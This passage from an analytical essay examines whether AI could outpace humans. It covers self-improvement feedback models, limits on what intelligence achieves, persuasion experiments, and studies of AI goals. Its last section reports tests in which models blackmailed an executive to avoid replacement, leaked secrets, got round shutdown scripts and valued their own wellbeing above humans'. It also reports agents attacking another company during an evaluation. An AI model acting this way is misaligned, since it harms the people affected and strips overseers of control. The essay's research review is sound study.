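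Eth and Davidson also measured effort by the number of human researchers, although they had more chips for their experiments every year. If the chips produced part of the progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less than the estimate implies. Software also may not keep improving at its past rate. Eth and Davidson cite a study of computer algorithms in general, which found that close to half the types had barely become more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

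### When experiments need scarce chips

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers would have to wait their turn for the same machines.

To include this in the model, let effort depend on labour L and on the computing power available for experiments, K:

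E = L^α · K^(1 − α)

If K is fixed and L grows with A, then E grows only as A^α, and progress accelerates only if α · r is more than 1. If α is one half, r has to exceed 2. In the case where r was 1.2, progress now slows down, with each doubling taking 1.15 times as long as the last instead of 0.93 times.

Under that formula, a company can still make up for any shortage of chips by adding enough researchers. If every experiment needs both, the limit is much stricter. With E = 2 / (1/L + 1/K), for example, effort is 1 when both inputs are 1, and with chips fixed, even an infinite number of researchers would raise it only to 2. Economists call inputs like these complements, and the case for a software explosion depends a good deal on whether labour and chips are complements in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test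 this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If each doubling of A halves the computing power an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the original condition on r applies again. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use less computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms has helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

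capability = min(A, T) · T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit ever larger models because their employers kept buying more chips, and might find different methods if the supply stopped growing.

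Time constrains AI research, just as chips do. A new model takes months to train, and each generation must exist before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*. He proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Larger gains in each generation cannot make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly. If every generation takes at least three months and doubles A, then A grows at most sixteen-fold a year.

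Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could cut the time each step takes towards zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a new way to make chips can take decades. He sketches a plausible course in which progress accelerates while AI takes over the research from people, settles into fast but steady exponential growth, and levels off as it approaches some ceiling. This would still be a drastic change, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year. Ord's result makes infinite growth less likely, but machines could overtake people without it.

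### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop as it stood in 2026, while people still did much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = r × u × 6.5

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort that comes with each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates without more staff or chips. They take r as 1 and find that u would have to be at least 15 percent for this to happen.

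Their rough estimate of u is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent a point, which makes the loop strength about 0.56. Each improvement then leads to another roughly 0.56 times as large, and the series adds up to 2.3 times the original gain. Feedback of that strength speeds up progress considerably but cannot sustain it.

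The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates of r and u. If r is 2.1, the highest value in the table of estimates, u needs to be only about 7 percent, so the 16-point average of 9 percent would be enough. That average may also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think u is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, u would now be about 17 percent. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that speeding up staff raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because staff are only one input.

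Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. That would put its present strength at only 0.1 to 0.2. Different views of how much AI raises productivity could explain most of the gap between this and 0.56. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28 in the same formula. Naam reads OpenAI's own data as further evidence that the loop is weak. He still expects progress to be very fast compared with nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

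Neither estimate conflicts with the rapid progress of 2026. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of the self-improvement loop with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, with a threshold of 1. In that model, sources outside the loop can drive fast progress while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

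### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies best placed to see how AI is improving AI research also sell the models, and all the figures in this paragraph are their own. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. The 2025 models beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

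None of these measures gives r or u. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows how much computing power the company thought worth using for AI coding, but this is an input to research rather than an output, and the hundredfold rise may have started from a very low level. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the use of coding agents grew rapidly inside OpenAI in 2026, much as it did everywhere else. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found that Anthropic's account reflected both sincere belief and "some marketing".

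People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust any estimate of u based on asking staff.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models tested on making a program or training method more efficient generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for the task, but the models often fail at complex debugging. This uneven skill is consistent with a loop in which AI quickly improves whatever a program can measure and then runs out of easy gains. It also means that AI progress could accelerate in improving algorithms but not in most other work, because the loop needs only the skills that produce better algorithms. Overtaking people generally would take many other skills.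 Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a system built for narrow work might discover a method that helped everywhere, such as learning from far fewer examples.

Revenue could also reinforce a weak software loop. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues add these channels to the software loop and find that progress accelerates if their combined strength exceeds 1. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the other channels have to contribute more than 0.44. These channels would work more slowly, because companies need years to build factories and power stations, and other people can obstruct construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

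### Measurements that would narrow the range

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could reduce much of the uncertainty by publishing how much computing power went into each model since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders need these figures to estimate r. Nobody outside the companies knows the share of spending that goes to AI labour.

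To find out whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more staff and others more computing power. As a cheaper substitute, companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would speed up progress by 5 percent and doubling both would speed it up by 60 percent, extra automated researchers would achieve little without extra chips. To measure u, a company could give some teams an older model and others a newer one, and compare the research they produce.

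Ord warns that even accurate measurements would leave the forecast uncertain. The growth model assumes that λ and β stay constant, but r could fall as the easy ideas run out, or rise as AI takes over tasks that still need people. A value above 1 this year is some evidence of an explosion but not proof, and if r is near 1, a small measurement error could reverse the forecast. He recommends tracking changes in r as well as its value, and having leading laboratories report their generation times.

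The most direct evidence would come from a company whose AI did nearly all its research while its staff and chips stopped growing. In the two cases above, the fifth doubling of software efficiency takes about four and a half months if r is 1.2 and nine months if r is 0.7. Observers could tell the two cases apart within two or three years. No leading company would choose to stop buying chips for that long, but a lasting shortage of chips, power or money could force one to.

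## How much power greater intelligence brings

Even if AI keeps improving, it may not gain much power as a result. The argument that AI will overtake biological intelligence assumes that a machine able to out-think everyone could also get its way. Critics reply that many events are unpredictable, that many facts come only from slow experiments, and that people control most of what a machine would need.

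### Intelligence and its setting

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Machines as a group are stronger and faster than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and Kelly expects artificial minds to be similarly uneven.

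Kelly may be right about minds, but his comparison with machines weakens his argument, because tractors, cranes and lorries took over most heavy work even though none can climb a tree. He admits that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its setting. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days on the sea floor. He thought that most of what people can do comes from language, tools and institutions that earlier generations built, and that millions of people with very high IQs have no unusual influence on the world. Luuk (2026) similarly argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Archimedes, however brilliant, could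 not have discovered relativity because he had neither algebraic notation nor the later measurements of light that prompted the theory.

This shows that a mind needs a suitable setting, but AI systems already have much of the setting that humans have. They have read a large part of the published record and work inside the computers that run banks, laboratories and offices. The brain matters too, since psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and none learned to talk. Differences in IQ between people are small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so they are a poor guide to what a much larger gap would do.

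### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is δ · e^(λt). A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, so the forecast horizon is

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

A clever forecaster can reduce δ by building better instruments or getting more out of the same data. But λ is a property of the system, so no forecaster can lower it just by thinking. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 6.9 e-folding times (ln 1,000), where an e-folding time is the period in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

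Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 a day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate 3.2 degrees has a horizon of ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate extend it to 30 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 50. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz therefore argued in 1969 that even near-perfect measurements might not extend detailed forecasts much beyond two or three weeks.

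Chaos strictly limits prediction, but it limits power less. The limit applies to everyone, and a navy that could forecast 30 days ahead would have a large advantage over one that could forecast only ten. An agent can also manage without long forecasts if it can keep observing and correcting. Engineers build some fighter aircraft to be unstable in flight, and a computer keeps them level by adjusting the controls many times a second. The computer needs to predict only as far as the next adjustment. Chaos rules out detailed plans fixed years in advance, but governments and companies don't gain power that way either. It matters more for actions that nobody can correct afterwards, such as starting a war.

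### Chance and forecasting

Heylighen argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in societies and markets because reliable information is limited. Crime statistics, for example, may help predict roughly where and when crime is likely, but not which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on the passing feelings and circumstances that decide it. More computing power helps far more with theorems, code and chess, where the problem contains all the information needed to solve it.

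The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, likewise argues that most tasks aren't like chess. Slow calculation limits people in chess, but missing knowledge or chance limits them in many other tasks. Narayanan told the digital-rights group EFF that people who expect superintelligence very soon tend to overlook this difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes his and Kapoor's testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think trained people are already close to the limit in both areas, which is set by "irreducible error".

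A common way to score forecasts shows what they mean. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the best available evidence gives an event probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Skill can remove only the second part. If p is 0.7 and good human forecasters say 0.6, their expected penalty is 0.22. A perfect forecaster's would still be 0.21, less than 5 percent lower.

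But such a small improvement can be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. Suppose the human forecasters' opinion sets a market price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if an event happens. Someone who knows the true chance is 70 percent stakes a quarter of their money on each of 100 such bets in turn. If they win 70 of them, they end up with nearly nine times what they started with.

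Companies have built forecasting systems by adding software that guides an ordinary language model through lengthy research. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on world events, people took the first two places and one of these systems came third. Astral Codex Ten judged in mid-2026 that the best people and the best systems were too close to tell apart. An AI system reportedly won the cup that September, though luck plays a large part in any single tournament.

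One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Nobody has publicly verified this. He said he couldn't repeat it because his system had already taken the easy money and rivals now had similar systems. Even if the story is true, the gain depended on how many people made mistakes and how much they were willing to bet.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. That seems premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people, and AI could match trained people without contradicting that.

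### Persuasion

There is stronger evidence against their view of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

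The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, with the system that had beaten them as a practice partner, did not close the gap. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of opinion change than the number of accurate claims. Sceptics can fairly say that this doesn't show a superhuman understanding of people. Outside an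 experiment, however, nobody would slow an AI system to human speed.

The AI system also had an advantage when small amounts of real money were at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI system increased it by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or any lasting effect on donations. The participants had volunteered for a long text conversation with a stranger, which most voters would not do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened.

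The experiments are evidence against the idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion. They do not refute the exact prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interest, because giving a few pence to charity is a weak test of that.

### Hard problems and ways around them

Some problems are hard for any computer because the possibilities multiply too fast to check them all, as in Heylighen's chess example. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time.

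The limit applies to methods that check every possibility, but solvers can often avoid doing that. In 2006 mathematicians proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, a problem with far too many routes to list. For most practical purposes, a route a few percent longer would have done just as well.

Encryption relies on the same arithmetic, since each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Intruders usually avoid that search by stealing a password or finding a mistake in the software around the encryption, and greater skill helps a lot with this kind of work. An AI agent can test an idea for breaking into a program within seconds and learn at once whether it worked, without building anything physical. Testers measure this skill by giving agents a simulated network and recording how far they get. Scores have risen quickly,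 and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that agents could also break into real systems.

Attackers also need to succeed only once. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking into each of 300 separate systems, it has about a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one. Whether that brings power depends on what the system controls and how quickly its owners react. Many tests of such agents have no active defenders, and defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws first.

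### Experiments that take time

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading every existing paper, because most of the necessary data do not exist yet and experiments on cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help researchers pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and researchers have to check them against reality.

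Kelly underrates how much scientists can still learn from data they already have. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades. It depended on those earlier experiments, but its predictions then saved researchers many new ones that would have taken months each.

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, tried to work out how much intelligence can speed up discovery when tests take a fixed time. In his simulation, published in November 2026, an agent chooses which hypothesis on a list to test next. The list has 100 real hypotheses and, in the harder scenarios, 900 useless ones. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others. Luuk represents intelligence as β, the chance that the agent picks the best available hypothesis rather than one at random.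 He set β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one.

If a share r of the available hypotheses is productive, an agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r. The superintelligent agent's advantage on each choice is therefore

speed-up = (0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

When half the hypotheses are productive, the speed-up is only 1.7, because guessing works nearly as well as choosing. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

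A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, regardless of which agent runs it. Two scenarios add ten chokepoints, where the agent has to wait for authorization. A test at a chokepoint takes 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at five levels of intelligence. The table gives the average time two of the agents took to make all the progress they could.

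| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk concludes that intelligence brings a large speed-up only where most ideas fail, and that even then the time each test takes limits the gain. In the physical scenario, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis still needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. He accepts that digital work is an exception, since digital tests can be almost instant.

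The ceiling of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. Since β cannot exceed 1, no agent could be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. When he lowered the baseline β to 0.009, the speed-up in the physical scenario rose to 55. Nobody has measured β for real scientists. Even a ninefold speed-up would be very large in practice. If each test took 100 days, the ordinary agent would need 24 years and the superintelligent one less than three.

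The model also leaves out much of what a superior mind might do. Every agent works from the same list, so none can think of a hypothesis that the others missed, design one experiment that answers many questions, or invent an instrument that makes later tests faster. Luuk acknowledges that the fixed test time is his strongest assumption, and that the model does not represent rivals racing one another. He rightly replies that new methods need slow testing of their own, but an instrument that takes a year to test may save years afterwards.

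### Permission and supplies

Luuk thinks that governments should worry less about how intelligent an AI system is than about what it can do and find out. He sums up an agent's impact as

I·K·C + K·C + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions that the agent's permissions, tools and position allow. All three run from 0 to 1. With no control, the total is zero however intelligent the agent is. With full control it is at least 1, even for an agent with no intelligence or knowledge at all. Luuk offers this as bookkeeping, not as a measured law. His evidence is that rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm.

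The formula takes control as given, so it can't show how hard it would be for a very intelligent agent to gain more. Luuk answers that well-designed institutions require several people to approve a critical action and check identities through separate channels, so persuading one official is not enough. In the digital case, the chokepoints in his simulation made the superintelligent agent nearly five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. He infers that approvals hold back clever agents disproportionately. But the chokepoints delayed the superintelligent agent by 41 units of time and the ordinary one by 56, and the superintelligent agent still finished in about a third of the ordinary agent's time. Real approvals may work better than the simulated ones, which only cause delay, because an official can refuse.

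AI systems also depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. A machine for printing the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. An AI system that stopped cooperating with people tomorrow would soon run short of replacements. This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by today's machines, but a weaker one against a gradual takeover, because human rulers and large companies also hold power through the continued cooperation of thousands of suppliers. Luuk concedes that commercial pressure favours giving AI systems broad permissions and removing approvals that slow them down. People may therefore give AI systems control that the systems could not have taken on their own.

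### How large an advantage has to be

A small advantage can settle a contest that has many rounds. Suppose two rivals stake one unit on each round until one of them has nothing left. If the better player wins each round with probability p and starts with a of the N units in play, that player's chance of taking everything is

(1 − x^a) / (1 − x^N), where x = (1 − p)/p

If two players start with 20 units each, one who wins 55 percent of rounds takes everything 98 percent of the time, and one who wins 51 percent does so 69 percent of the time. But a newcomer who starts with one unit out of 40 and wins 55 percent of rounds has only an 18 percent chance of taking everything, and would have to win 90 percent of rounds to raise that chance to 89 percent. A machine with few resources would thus need overwhelming superiority, while one that people had already put in charge of money, staff and equipment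 might need only a slight edge.

In real contests, the weaker side can find allies, change the rules or refuse to play, and people control AI's power supply. But an AI system that its developers can copy and restart may survive losses that would eliminate a human rival. If rivals have equally good systems, neither gains an edge. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then move to the companies that supply the systems, since those companies decide what their models will argue for.

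Forecasting is the closest to a clean test of whether people are already near the limit of possible performance. Astral Codex Ten suggests watching whether AI systems level off once they match the best human forecasters or keep pulling ahead, and expects a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later. If they level off at forecasting while still improving at mathematics and code, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about an important kind of task. For persuasion, researchers would have to test repeated conversations, higher stakes and requests that clearly harm the person who agrees, and compare AI systems with friends and doctors as well as strangers.

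Laboratories could measure the quantity that Luuk had to assume by giving AI systems and experienced scientists the same unsolved problem, equipment and budget for experiments, then counting how many experiments each needed. Banks and power companies could test their approval procedures by having an AI system try to talk several employees into authorizing something they should refuse. If the AI systems needed nearly as many experiments as the scientists and rarely persuaded a second employee, greater intelligence would bring much less power than the argument for eclipse assumes.

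## Whether today's systems pursue goals of their own

If greater intelligence brings even modest power, it matters what goals highly intelligent systems would pursue. The philosophers who examined that question left much of the answer to experiment. Since 2025, several groups have tested language models for goals that nobody gave them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company during an evaluation, which provided evidence that no experiment had been planned to collect.

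### Four explanations of one action

Suppose a model disables a program that is about to switch it off. It may have understood its instructions to require this, or it may have been removing an obstacle to finishing a task. It may rank staying on above being switched off whenever it is asked to compare the two, or it may want to stay on regardless of its task. A single action can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to change the circumstances and see how the model behaves.

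| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Following an instruction | The behaviour changes when the instruction changes, and stops at the limits the instruction sets |
| Pursuing a task past its intended limits | The system breaks a limit that its own reasoning mentions, but only where this helps the task |
| Holding stable preferences | The system ranks outcomes the same way in different wordings and settings, and the ranking predicts what it does elsewhere |
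| Wanting something for itself | The system works towards an outcome that no task calls for, and gives up success at its task to get it |

Someone can rank one option above another without wanting either. A person may always rate Venice above Vienna and never book a ticket to either city. An agent can also want something and still give it up when asked. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mentions his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A machine could similarly prefer to keep running and still let people switch it off.

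Sceptics such as LeCun and Zador deny that AI would have a desire to dominate, which would require a system that wants something for itself. Omohundro argues that ordinary goals give a machine reason to resist shutdown, and his argument requires only a system that pursues its task past the intended limits.

Evidence of goals is harder to interpret in language models than in animals. A model, like a novelist, can write in the voice of a character who fears death, so what it writes about its motives is weak evidence for or against its having goals of its own.

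### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model handled a company's email and had instructions to pursue a goal, such as promoting American industry. In the main test, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In other tests, the models could leak secrets to a competitor.

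Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They often did so despite direct commands not to, so simple obedience can't explain the behavior.

Showing that the models wanted to survive is much harder. A replaced model cannot pursue its assigned goal, so blackmail served that goal too. The emails also contained little besides the threat of replacement and a means of stopping it. For a model that has learned from a great deal of fiction, blackmail is the obvious next step in such a story.

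To check for play-acting, Anthropic told Claude to judge whether it was in a test before acting. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that the models misbehaved because they recognised the test. It doesn't rule out that Claude was acting out a story, since characters in a story treat its events as real. The researchers also didn't assign the two conclusions at random, so whatever led Claude to write that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the results.

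### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test. A model had to solve a list of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it got round the script and answered further problems.

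Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the instruction explicitly applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

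Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the instructions a developer sets before the user writes anything. This is a concern for developers, who normally put their safety rules there.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the test with its own Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided effort to finish what it took to be its main job. The model stopped resisting when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first.

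In the team's other variations, according to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt explained that they could allow it by continuing to use the command. They also stopped when the prompt said their operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been resisting because they wanted to survive, that news should have made them resist more. Their behavior fits better with a habit of finishing tasks, which would weaken once the explanation made it clear that the operators no longer wanted the task done.

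Ambiguity is a poor explanation for some of the results. One of the prompts in Palisade's earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which leaves little room for misreading, yet OpenAI's reasoning models often disobeyed such instructions. In the discussion below *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter proposed instead that a model can work out that staying on would help with many goals, but does not treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. Another distinguished a *narrow* reason to stay on, which comes from the current task and ends with it, from a *general* one that training would leave in the model whatever its task. The narrow reason is enough to explain Palisade's results, but they would look much the same if a weak general one existed as well.

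Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from these trials that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. Nothing harmful depended on the models' compliance, this was one study of one task, most of the resistance after clear instructions came from Grok 4, and further clarification removed it. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast of catastrophe, but they are less reassuring for operators, who may not find the right wording on the first try in an emergency.

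Palisade's models always had unfinished work, so the experiment could not distinguish a wish to stay on from a wish to finish. A scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it pleads or bargains against the shutdown or tries to make the user feel guilty, but not if it offers to finish a job, export data or write notes for a successor. A model that pleaded to stay on when it had no work left would be much better evidence of a desire to keep running than one that wanted to reach the next mathematics problem.

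### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that hold across many choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models, again and again, which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping the order in which the two appeared. From the answers they fitted a score for each outcome:

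P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ² is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the curve that turns the result into a probability. If x's average value is one point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

An agent without consistent preferences fits such a formula badly because its choices run in circles, like those of Grace's fruit trader. Answering by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in less than 1 percent for the largest models, and the scores matched the models' choices better as models grew. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest fitted score more than 60 percent of the time.

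Some of the preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's, and that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed. But they were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, the opposite of what a growing wish to dominate would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also note that expressing dislike of a change in values on a questionnaire is different from resisting the change.

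Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) have since challenged the fit to a single set of scores in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus noise, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. They tested this on seven models with publicly released weights. One of OpenAI's models, asked whom a runaway car should hit, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Noise around one ranking could not explain the pattern of such inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

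Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several internally consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. This is plausible for a program that learned from millions of authors who disagreed. On the car dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had a single ranking, and a small DeepSeek model behaved as if it had nearly five, though that number is rough because the method becomes unreliable at around five. These models were much smaller than the largest ones in *Utility Engineering*, and consistency seems to rise with size, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

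The same experiments show a deeper problem with inferring desires from rankings. Chawla and colleagues also asked the models which of two American cities had more people. An older Gemma model's answers fitted one consistent ranking, but that isn't evidence that it wanted some cities to be larger than others. A consistent ranking of outcomes may likewise be a summary of what people usually call good and bad, learned from text just as the populations were.

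Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found another inconsistency when they asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two estimated prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. The models were guessing somebody else's preferences, so the result bears more on the method than on what the models themselves might want.

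In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) directly tested whether a ranking also makes a model do anything. They first repeated the preference experiment on seven newer models and confirmed the earlier result. The fitted scores predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back from the fit.

Then they offered the models rewards. Each model wrote an essay, a grant summary, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated cause if the entry won. One entry could win funding for a cause the model ranked highly, and the other for a cause it ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the cause compared the two entries, over 8,400 pairs in all.

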